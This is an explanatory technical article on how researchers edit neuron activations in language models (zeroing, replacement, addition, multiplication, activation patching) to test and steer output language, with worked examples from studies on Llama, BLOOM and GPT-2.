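# Adding to and multiplying activations to test what neurons do: language arithmetic, replacement and difference-of-means steering

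## Neurons, layers and language-specific neurons

A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns a prompt into an answer. Researchers can change some of these numbers during a run to find out what they do. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Arithmetics* with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. One prompt was the German question "Wie geht es dir heute?" ("How are you today?"), with no request to answer in another language. While the model ran, they switched off neurons that are active mainly on German text and raised the activations of neurons that are active mainly on Japanese text. The model answered in Japanese with "今日は元気です。" ("I'm well today").

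Output language is a convenient test case because a simple classifier can check it, whatever the answer is about. Researchers can replace an activation with a fixed value, add to it, multiply it, or add a difference between two averages. Comparing these edits requires knowing where the activations are in the model and how researchers decide that a neuron is "German".

### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

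Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each of the model's 32 layers computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Because layers only add to the stream, a contribution from layer 20 is still in the final sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

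A layer has two parts. Attention carries information between tokens, and the feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. Language-specific neurons, as the term is used here, belong to the feed-forward layer. Llama models use a gated version of it, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, write in essence as

$$h = (\mathrm{act}(xW_1) \otimes xW_3)\,W_2$$

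Here $x$ is the feed-forward layer's input, $h$ is the output it adds to the residual stream, and $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $W_1$ and $W_3$ each turn the 4,096 numbers of $x$ into 14,336 numbers, and $W_2$ turns 14,336 numbers back into 4,096. The function $\mathrm{act}$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative numbers to values slightly below zero.

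Now write $a_j$ for entry $j$ of $\mathrm{act}(xW_1)$, $u_j$ for entry $j$ of $xW_3$, and $w_j$ for row $j$ of $W_2$. Multiplying a vector by a matrix amounts to scaling each row of the matrix by the matching entry and adding up the rows, so

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{14336} a_j\,u_j\,w_j$$

The rows $w_j$ do not change after training, so the feed-forward layer always adds a weighted sum of the same 14,336 vectors to the stream. A neuron is one term of this sum, and its activation $a_j$ is the coefficient, which depends on the text. The model has 32 layers, for a total of 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons.

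In a model without the gate, such as the older multilingual model BLOOM, $u_j$ drops out and the activation alone scales the fixed vector $w_j$. With the gate, the effect of an activation also depends on $u_j$, which differs from token to token and can be negative. Raising $a_j$ by 0.5 adds $w_j$ to the output where $u_j$ is 2 and subtracts it where $u_j$ is −2. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the product $a_j u_j$ as the signal that acts on the output. Most work on language-specific neurons still measures only $a_j$.

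### How LAPE selects neurons

Tang and colleagues also devised the usual method for finding language-specific neurons, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It measures how concentrated a neuron's activity is in a few languages.

The first step is to run the model on a lot of text in each language and count how often each neuron is active, which means an activation above zero. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language for seven languages; Gurgurov and colleagues used 500 megabytes of web text and Wikipedia per language for 21. The result is one activation probability per neuron and language. These probabilities need not add up to 1, because a neuron can be active on half of all tokens in every language, so the second step divides each by their sum. The third step takes the entropy of the normalised values $p'_k$:

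$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Entropy is zero when all the activity is in one language and highest when the activity is spread evenly, reaching $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ for three languages and $\ln 21 \approx 3.04$ for 21. Three invented neurons illustrate this.

| Neuron | German | Japanese | Spanish | Normalised | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.394 |
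| Unselective | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 1.095 |
| Rarely active | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.394 |

For the selective neuron, the Japanese term contributes 0.90 × 0.1054 = 0.0948 and the other two contribute 0.05 × 2.9957 = 0.1498 each, for a total entropy of 0.394. The unselective neuron's entropy is very close to the maximum.

The rarely active neuron is inactive on more than 99% of Japanese tokens, yet it gets the same score as the selective one because normalisation removes the overall level of activity. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore keep only neurons whose activation probability for at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all such probabilities. From these, they select the neurons with the lowest scores, using cut-offs from 1% to 5%. They then count a neuron as specific to a given language only if its probability for that language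 exceeds the same 95th-percentile threshold.

That threshold is demanding. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the 95th percentile at 0.554 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. They ran LAPE on eleven programming languages and English, so the figure for 21 natural languages will differ somewhat. They also warn that the selection depends heavily on these thresholds.

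The procedure allows a neuron to qualify for several languages. A 1% selection from Llama-3.1-8B contains about 4,590 neurons, but the counts that Gurgurov and colleagues report for 21 languages at 1% add up to 10,074. The average selected neuron therefore counts for more than two languages, so the term "language-specific" somewhat overstates how selective these neurons are.

### Language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

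At the 1% cut-off, Gurgurov and colleagues find 61 neurons for English, 284 for German, 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan.

English has the fewest language-specific neurons in other models as well. Tang and colleagues counted 836 English neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, against roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of six other languages, and guessed that a language that dominates the training data needs fewer neurons of its own. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, see the same pattern and suggest that English relies on broadly distributed features. The way LAPE defines "active" explains at least part of the pattern, including the count of 61. LAPE counts a neuron as active only when its activation is above zero, but the activation function also lets small negative values through, and those can differ between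 languages too. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared the full range of activation values, 63 to 72% of the neurons that stood out for English had a negative average on English text, and LAPE misses all of these.

The high counts may reflect script rather than language. Chinese, Tibetan and Hindi (781 neurons) all have scripts of their own, and a neuron that responds to Chinese characters will look the same as one that responds to the Chinese language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by transliterating the same sentences into Latin letters and running LAPE again. In Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi in its native script and Hindi in Latin script activated sets of neurons that barely overlapped, and the romanised set did not match the English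 one either. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. The neurons LAPE finds therefore seem to respond largely to the look of the text, and only a little to grammar.

Languages that share a script and an ancestry also share neurons. Swedish and Danish have 290 in common, or 69% of the 420 Swedish neurons and 67% of the 431 Danish ones. (The text of *Language Arithmetics* gives higher percentages, which do not match its own table of counts.) Dividing the shared neurons by all neurons in either set gives an overlap of 0.52. Verma and colleagues mostly found overlaps below 0.3 between two scripts of the same language. On this measure, Swedish and Danish overlap more than Hindi does across two scripts, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and sets of languages.

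Most of the selected neurons are in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, they are concentrated in layers 17 to 28. Their number is highest at layers 27 and 28, with only small peaks before layer 16. Gurgurov and colleagues found much the same in the three other models they examined.

Language-specific neurons were distributed differently in older models. In LLaMA-2-70B, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 of them in the second layer alone, around 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. They attributed this to the early layers translating every language into a common internal representation and the last layers translating it back into the words of a particular language. Gurgurov and colleagues cite work by Kojima and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues that also reports concentrations of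 these neurons in the early and late layers.

A model's age doesn't fully explain where its language-specific neurons are, though. BLOOM predates LLaMA-2, and in its 7-billion-parameter version Tang and colleagues found at most four neurons per language in any of the first 20 of its 30 layers. BLOOM's training data was a much more even mix of languages than LLaMA-2's, which might explain the difference, but Llama-3.1's data was only about 5% non-English and its neurons are also in late layers. Gurgurov and colleagues offer only differences in architecture or training data as an explanation. The choice of languages matters too. When Kargaran and colleagues compared programming languages in the same Llama-3.1-8B model, the largest group of selected neurons was in layers 0 to 4.

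### Correlation and intervention

LAPE measures only how a neuron's activity correlates with the language of the text, not how that activity affects the output. A neuron could be active on most Chinese tokens but add a vector that later layers hardly use, or that dozens of other neurons also add. Conversely, a neuron that is equally active in all languages, and so is not language-specific by LAPE, could be essential for writing Chinese.

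An intervention directly tests what a neuron does by changing its activation while the model runs. The prompt and the trained weights stay the same, and the later layers compute from the changed value. Gurgurov and colleagues have the model pick the most probable token at every step, so any difference between the edited and unedited output comes from the edit. It can still be unclear what the edit did inside the model. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, point out that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so an edit to a "German" neuron may also disturb something else.

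Studies that intervene on neurons have often found that how active a neuron is does not match how much effect it has. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons in 17 models by activation times gradient, an estimate of how much the model's prediction error depends on each neuron, and removed the top fraction for each language. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. The corresponding effect for English was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 12 of them, on a small test set of 44 sentences per language. In the same paper, ranking neurons by how strongly they respond to a language gave a different list from ranking them by how much they matter.

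Tests of the neurons that LAPE selects have given mixed results. When Tang and colleagues set the Chinese neurons of LLaMA-2-70B to zero, the effect was fairly selective. GPT-4's grade for the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while its grade for French answers fell only from 4.19 to 3.56. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) ran a similar test on the smaller LLaMA-2-7B but measured exam accuracy instead. Removing the English neurons moved the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English, from 45.79% to 45.76%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 42.49%. The two results are compatible if these neurons mainly serve to produce text in a language, since a multiple-choice answer is only a single letter.

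*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaced the activations of LAPE's English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their averages on other languages and found no measurable damage to the model's predictions of English text. The same edit to the English neurons selected by the paper's own method, many of which have negative activations, raised the prediction error on English Wikipedia by 1.47 nats per token. On geometric average, the model gave the correct next token less than a quarter of its former probability.

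## Replacing activations with fixed values

The simplest way to intervene on a neuron is replacement. While the model runs, the researcher discards the activation the model has computed and writes in a value chosen beforehand:

$$a_{t,j} \leftarrow c_j \quad \text{for every token } t$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at token $t$, and $c_j$ is the chosen value, which can differ between neurons but is the same at every token and for every prompt.

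### What replacement removes

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.2, 1.6 and 0.6 on three successive tokens. Replacing each value with their average makes the activation 0.8 on all three, so it no longer provides any information about which token the model is processing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses this property to define "total ablation", in which the new value must be statistically independent of the input.

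In a gated model such as Llama, a neuron adds $a_j u_j w_j$ to the feed-forward layer's output. Replacement fixes only $a_j$, so the coefficient of $w_j$ still changes with $u_j$. The following example uses invented values for $u_j$.

| Token | $a_j$ | $u_j$ | Unedited $a_j u_j$ | After zeroing | After replacement with 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Second | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
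| Third | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

Zeroing $a_j$ removes the neuron's whole contribution. Setting it to 0.8 leaves a contribution that still varies from token to token, but only because $u_j$ does. To fix the contribution at a nonzero value, a researcher would have to replace the product $a_j u_j$.

Replacing an activation with a fixed value removes its information about the current token, which is often the purpose of the experiment. Suppose a researcher zeroes a "German" neuron and the model still answers in German. The neuron's activation no longer depends on the prompt, so the model must be getting the language from somewhere else. If the researcher had only halved the activation, it would still have been higher on German text than on other text, and the model might have been relying on that difference. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) gives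 the same reason for fixing a value, treating a unit's influence as removed only when its activation doesn't depend on the input.

Setting a neuron to a fixed value can also test whether it has a causal effect. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) set selected units to the values they typically have when a concept is present, "irrespective of their input". They write this as a do-operation, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality for setting a variable from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. For example, a barometer's needle normally moves with the weather, but forcing it to "storm" does not cause a storm. Similarly, a neuron that is active on German text may not cause the model to produce German, and setting its value by hand is a way to test this.

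### Choosing the value

Setting a neuron's activation to zero tests whether the model depends on that neuron. In a feed-forward layer, this removes the neuron's term from the layer's sum, but the result may be unusual input for later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state.

The usual alternative is the neuron's mean over a broad dataset. This tests more narrowly whether the model depends on how the neuron's value on this token differs from its typical level. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues for the mean as the most general estimate of a withheld value. A median serves much the same purpose, but a few very large activations affect it less. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) observes that activations often cluster around one peak, so it also tries the most common value.

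The choice can change the result a lot. Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacement can hurt a model. It deletes information that later layers would have used, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model has to supply "John". For the median component, the damage with the best constant was 11.1% of the damage from zeroing and 33.0% of the damage from mean replacement. Most of the apparent importance of a component under zeroing therefore came from the value they had put in, not from the information they had taken out. (The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the figures may not carry over to single neurons.)

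*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that in image classifiers, setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with the mean.

When researchers want to steer a model towards a language, they take the mean or median activation from text in that language alone. Writing Japanese averages into Japanese neurons while the model reads a German question inserts false information, because the later layers receive activations typical of Japanese text. Li and Janson try to minimise this effect, but here the researcher wants it. This replacement tests whether these neurons are enough to produce Japanese, whereas zeroing them tests whether the model can produce Japanese without them.

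### Activation patching

The replacement value can also come from the same model's run on another prompt, which is called activation patching or an interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome".

If zeroing some activation makes "Rome" less likely, the reason remains unclear. The activation could have carried the landmark, the fact that the sentence is in English, or the fact that it is about a location. Patching separates these possibilities:

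1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the probability has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so if replacing the activation has an effect, the activation carried information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest testing for information about the prompt's language by taking the activation from "Il Colosseo è dentro", which keeps the landmark and changes the language.

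A patched value comes from running the model on a second prompt, so it is fixed with respect to the current prompt but is not one constant for all prompts. It carries information about the second prompt. When a researcher makes that prompt by changing a detail of the first, this includes whatever the two have in common. Li and Janson therefore class this kind of patching as partial, not total, ablation.

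Patching tests whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour by overwriting it in a run that shows the behaviour. It can also test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, by copying it from that run into one without the behaviour. The two tests can disagree when components are redundant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the output. Overwriting one of them leaves the output intact, so neither looks necessary, but restoring either one brings the output back. Language-specific neurons may be redundant in the same way, since each language has hundreds of them.

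Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, applied patching to sums. They gave the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers, and copied activations from the first run into the second. If $r$ is the answer to the first question and $r'$ the answer to the second, they measured the effect as

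$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)-P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')-P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

where $P$ is the probability in the unedited second run and $P^*$ the probability after patching. If patching raises $r$ from 2% to 5% and lowers $r'$ from 60% to 40%, the two terms are 1.5 and 0.5 and the effect is 1.0.

The choice of the second question determined what the experiment tested. When its numbers were random, the later feed-forward layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all feed-forward layers, measured on a log scale. When both questions had the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, that share fell to 4.4%. These layers therefore seem to deal with the answer more than with the numbers being added.

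Stolfo and colleagues then patched layer 19 one number at a time. They use "neuron" for each of the 4,096 entries of the feed-forward layer's output, not for the units that feed into it. They ranked the entries by effect and compared the top 400 across tasks. Sums in digits and sums in words shared 50% of these entries. Sums and a task of finding a number in the prompt shared only 22 to 23%, even though both require a number as the answer. Sums and factual questions shared 9 to 10%, about what two random rankings would give. As the paper acknowledges, the rankings don't reflect how large each effect was, so a 50% overlap doesn't mean that half of the effect came from the shared entries.

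### Zeroing and steering with averages

Replacing the activations of language-specific neurons goes back to Tang and colleagues, who began with zero as the fixed value. They used LAPE to select 1% of the neurons and zeroed one language's set at a time. The Chinese set in LLaMA-2-70B was about 0.2% of all neurons. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, on a million tokens of recent Wikipedia text per language.

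Zeroing a language's neurons raised perplexity mainly for that language. Other ways of selecting neurons gave less clear results. For example, when the entropy formula used average activations instead of activation probabilities, zeroing the Indonesian neurons also hurt the model's Spanish. LAPE gave similarly selective results in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2.

In a test of written answers, zeroing the model's Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. In all six languages graded, answers got their lowest grade when that language's own neurons were zeroed.

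Zeroing one language's neurons sometimes lowered another language's grades more than its own. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered grades by 0.96 points for Vietnamese, 1.00 for French and 1.02 for Spanish. Zeroing the Japanese neurons hurt Chinese slightly more than Japanese (1.09 against 1.02 points), and roughly a quarter of the neurons for these two languages overlap. French answers did almost as badly without the Spanish neurons (2.57) as without the French ones (2.50). The grades are good evidence that a language depends on its own neurons, but much weaker evidence that other languages don't depend on them.

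In one example, Tang and colleagues zeroed the model's Chinese neurons and asked it in simplified Chinese for a climber's impressions from the top of Mount Everest. The model still wrote about standing on the summit, but in traditional characters mixed with English.

The same paper also ran the opposite experiment. LLaMA-2 often answers in the wrong language when the question is not in English, so Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the question's language to their average activation in that language. (The phrase "increasing their activation value" leaves open what happened to neurons already above the average. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the method as setting neurons to their averages, which makes it replacement.)

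| Language | Answers in the right language, unedited | Same, steered | GPT-4 grade, unedited | Same, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 99% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| French | 73% | 90% | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81% | 93% | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60% | 97% | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% | 99% | 4.16 | 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% | 100% | 2.86 | 2.91 |

The effect on language is large. Tang and colleagues also call the improvement in quality remarkable, which seems too strong because the average grade rose by only 0.16 points and the grade for Vietnamese fell. The grades may not be very sensitive to language. Without the edit, answers meant to be in Indonesian scored 4.16 even though 60% of them were in other languages.

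In all of these runs, the question was already in the target language, so the edit reinforced a cue in the prompt. Tang and colleagues give only one example of switching between languages, which isn't enough to tell how often it works. They zeroed the Spanish neurons, activated the Chinese ones and asked in Spanish how to manage time better. The model gave fluent advice in Chinese, except for the first word, which was the English "Time".

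### Replacement with medians

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*. They adapted a method from Suau and colleagues, which selects units by how well they detect a concept, to select units by how well they detect a language.

Kojima and colleagues ran each model on 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each unit's values over the tokens of each text. They then scored each unit by average precision, which measures how well its value predicts that a text is in a given language, such as German. A unit scores 1 if its value is higher on every German text than on any other text. They kept the 1,000 units with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose values are reliably lower on German. LAPE would tend to miss the second group because it selects neurons whose values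 are often above zero.

Their units include more than neurons in the feed-forward sense. They count 1,359,872 units in Llama-2-7B, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons. Counting every output of every weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers gives the larger number.

During generation, they replaced the activation of each of the 2,000 units with its median on target-language text. The models started from an empty prompt and wrote 100 short texts per language. The table gives the forcing rate, which is the share of texts that a language classifier assigned to the target language, averaged over the six languages.

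| Model | Unedited | Highest 1,000 replaced | Lowest 1,000 replaced | All 2,000 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

The low-scoring units matter a lot. For Chinese in BLOOM, replacing only these units raised the forcing rate from 6% to 89%, while replacing only the high-scoring ones lowered it to 1%. Llama-2 was much harder to steer than the two models deliberately trained on a mix of languages. Excluding English, which Llama-2 writes by default, its average forcing rate rose from about 1% to 25%, with French at only 7% and Chinese at 50%.

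The forcing rate generally rose until Kojima and colleagues had replaced somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 units, but beyond that the text degenerated. Suau and colleagues had seen the same effect with the concept "bird" in GPT-2. When they fixed 60 units, a story that began "Once upon a time" turned to house sparrows. When they fixed 200 of the more than 400,000 units, the story ended by repeating the word "bird" over and over.

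The forcing rate also doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so Kojima and colleagues added a translation task. They prompted the model to translate an English sentence "into a target language" without naming one. On the FLORES-200 test sentences, replacing activations in Llama-2-7B raised the forcing rate from at most 4% to between 58% and 77%. BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, also rose, for example from 2.6 to 17.7 for German. The other two models changed language more often than before, but their translations hardly improved. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" when the activations of its German units were replaced.

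Naming a language in the prompt mostly overrode the edit. When Kojima and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for German, replacing the activations of any other language's units produced that language at most 3% of the time. The one exception was when they asked for Japanese and replaced the activations of the Chinese units, which produced Chinese in 96% of the translations. They suggest that an explicit request activates the named language's units, which may offset the edit, and that Llama-2's Japanese and Chinese units behave alike.

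They also asked for German while replacing the German units' activations with fixed medians. The model already wrote German 96% of the time, and the edit raised this to 99%, but BLEU fell from 32.8 to 24.4. Japanese showed the same pattern, and its BLEU fell from 24.3 to 19.7. The medians were typical of the right language, but they were the same at every word, and the model had probably been using the variation between words to translate.

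## Adding to activations and multiplying them

Addition raises an activation by the same amount at every token, so unlike replacement, it preserves the activation's variation between tokens. Gurgurov and colleagues combine addition with multiplication by zero and call this language arithmetic.

### Language arithmetic

Suppose the question is in German and the answer should be in Japanese. For every Japanese neuron $j$, the edit is

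$$a_{t,j} \leftarrow a_{t,j} + b_j \quad \text{for every token } t$$

where $b_j$ is the neuron's mean activation on Japanese text. For every German neuron, it is

$$a_{t,j} \leftarrow 0 \cdot a_{t,j}$$

All other neurons keep the activations that the model computes. Gurgurov and colleagues also test the addition alone, without touching the German neurons.

Multiplying by zero is the same as the zeroing that Tang and colleagues used, so only the addition differs from their method.

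Gurgurov and colleagues also allow "a small negative value" in place of zero. Zero was enough when they forced a language, but not in a separate test where they switched off one widely used language after another. There they set the neurons to −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where no value between 0 and −2 had worked. These values are not small if they apply to $a_j$ itself, because the activation function in both models never goes below about −0.28. An English neuron whose activation is replaced with −1 (not multiplied by it) would add its vector with the opposite sign from when it is active, and more strongly than at any negative activation the model could produce.

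### A common form for all the edits

Each of these edits has the form

$$a \leftarrow m\,a + b$$

with a factor $m$ and a shift $b$ for each neuron. Replacement has $m = 0$, addition has $m = 1$, and multiplication has $b = 0$. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, write about a dozen steering methods this way and find that most of them leave $m$ at 1 and differ only in how they calculate the shift.

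Multiplying an activation by $m$ and then adding $b$ changes its mean over the tokens of a text from $\mu$ to $m\mu + b$, and its standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $|m|\sigma$. For example, a Japanese neuron might have activations of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens of a German question, and a mean activation of 0.8 on Japanese text.

| Edit | $m$ | $b$ | Edited activations | Mean | Standard deviation |
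|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement with 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Addition of 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Multiplication by 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.4, 0.8, 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

Replacement gives the neuron its Japanese mean but removes all variation. Multiplication by 4 reaches the same mean, but it quadruples the variation and pushes the first token's activation further below zero. Addition leaves the variation unchanged. For any $m$ other than zero, subtracting $b$ and dividing by $m$ recovers the original activation, so the edit deletes no information about the token, though later layers may still be unable to use it.

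Addition also overshoots the neuron's level on Japanese text by a quarter, because its mean on the German question was already 0.2 and adding 0.8 takes it to 1.0. A test that compares adding $b$ with replacing by $b$ therefore varies the size of the change as well as the operation. To compare only the operations, a researcher could add 0.6, which gives 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, with the same mean as replacement. That 0.6 is the difference between the neuron's means on Japanese text and on the German question, and difference-of-means steering is based on this kind of difference.

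The overshoot is largest when the text is already in the target language. On Japanese text, the neuron's mean is 0.8 before the edit and 1.6 after it. Replacement would have left the mean at 0.8. Gurgurov and colleagues deliberately make this kind of edit in some of their tests, such as when they raise a language's neurons on a reading task in that same language. The overshoot probably also happens during language forcing. Once the model starts to answer in Japanese, its own Japanese words become part of its input, which should activate the Japanese neurons even without the edit. If the edit stays on, it still adds 0.8 at every token.

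*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark from Gurgurov's group, makes the size of the edit adjustable. Addition becomes $a \leftarrow a + \alpha b$ and replacement becomes $a \leftarrow \alpha b$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Zeroing the neurons of other languages is optional. Language arithmetic is the case $\alpha = 1$. The same $\alpha$ doesn't produce the same activations under both methods. On Japanese text, addition with $\alpha = 1$ produces the same mean activation as replacement with $\alpha = 2$.

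### Adding before or after the gate

In Llama's gated feed-forward layer, neuron $j$ contributes $a_j u_j w_j$. A researcher can add $b_j$ to the activation before the model multiplies it by $u_j$, or to the product afterwards:

$$(a_j + b_j)\,u_j w_j = a_j u_j w_j + b_j u_j w_j$$

$$(a_j u_j + b_j)\,w_j = a_j u_j w_j + b_j w_j$$

When the addition comes before the product, $u_j$ scales the added term, so the term's size and sign depend on the input. When the addition comes after the product, the added term is the same vector $b_j w_j$ at every token. The difference can be large, as the example neuron shows with invented values for $u_j$.

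| Token | $a_j$ | $u_j$ | Unedited $a_j u_j$ | 0.8 added before the product | 0.8 added after the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.1 | 1.5 | −0.15 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.50 | −1.30 | 0.30 |

At the third token, the two versions move the output in opposite directions along $w_j$.

When a researcher adds after the product, the edit changes the layer's output by $\sum_j b_j w_j$, which is the same at every token and for every prompt. Adding that vector to the residual stream after the layer would have the same effect. This version of language arithmetic therefore builds a steering vector from the output vectors of selected neurons. An addition before the product can't be reduced to a fixed vector, because $u_j$ scales each neuron's addition by an amount that varies between tokens.

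Scaling $a_j$ gives the same result as scaling $a_j u_j$, so multiplication does not have this ambiguity. The zeroing step of language arithmetic is therefore the same in both versions.

Gurgurov and colleagues say they edit the "post-activation tensor after the gated projection layer". This most likely means $a_j$, before it is multiplied by $u_j$. In the usual Llama code, "gate projection" is the name of the matrix $W_1$, and the $a_j$ are its outputs after the activation function. LAPE also measures $a_j$, and it would be odd to add an average of $a_j$ to $a_j u_j$. But the phrase could also refer to the output of the whole gated step, and the paper is unclear on this point. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code released with the paper.

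### Neurons shared by the source and target languages

A neuron can be specific to both the source and the target language, in which case both halves of language arithmetic apply to it. The result depends on their order. Zeroing and then adding gives

$$0 \cdot a + b = b$$

which is replacement with the target-language mean. Adding and then zeroing gives

$$0 \cdot (a + b) = 0$$

which switches the neuron off. A program could also take shared neurons off the source-language list before doing anything, and the result would then be $a + b$.

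The order of zeroing and adding hardly matters for German and Japanese, because languages in non-Latin scripts share few neurons with those in Latin script, but it matters a lot for closely related languages. At the 1% cut-off in Llama-3.1-8B, 290 of the 431 Danish neurons are also Swedish. Suppose we force a Danish answer to a Swedish question. If we zero the Swedish neurons first, the intervention replaces the activations of two thirds of the Danish neurons and adds to existing activations only in the other 141. If we add first, zeroing leaves only those 141 Danish neurons active. Afrikaans shares 250 of its 455 neurons with Dutch, so the order would determine what happens to 55% of them.

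Gurgurov and colleagues describe the two halves of language arithmetic as simultaneous and do not give an order for shared neurons, so the order also has to be checked in the code. The order affects how to interpret any comparison with replacement. If zeroing comes first, language arithmetic and replacement do the same thing to every shared neuron, and their results should be more similar for Swedish and Danish than for German and Japanese.

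### Weakening neurons by different amounts

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor between zero and one, instead of by zero, weakens the neuron but keeps its variation, scaled down by the same factor. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make language models produce less toxic text. Its method, AurA, gives each neuron its own factor, which is smaller the better the neuron detects toxicity.

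They ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia and recorded each neuron's highest value in each comment. From these values they calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment produces a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron that can't tell them apart scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The factor is

$$m = 1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

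so an AUROC of 0.6 gives a factor of 0.8, an AUROC of 0.75 gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets zero. Neurons at or below 0.5 stay as they are. This leaves out neurons with reliably *lower* values on toxic text, although units of that kind turned out to matter a great deal when Kojima and colleagues steered towards a language.

AurA scales the outputs of the weight matrices outside attention, before the activation function, which differs slightly from scaling $a_j$. In a Llama or Mistral model, halving an input of 2 lowers the activation by more than half, from 1.76 to 0.73, but halving an input of −4 moves the activation further from zero, from −0.07 to −0.24. Scaling before the activation function allows the factors to be built into the weights. Multiplying one row of a weight matrix and its bias by $m$ has the same effect as editing the neuron during every run, and adds no computation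 when the model is in use.

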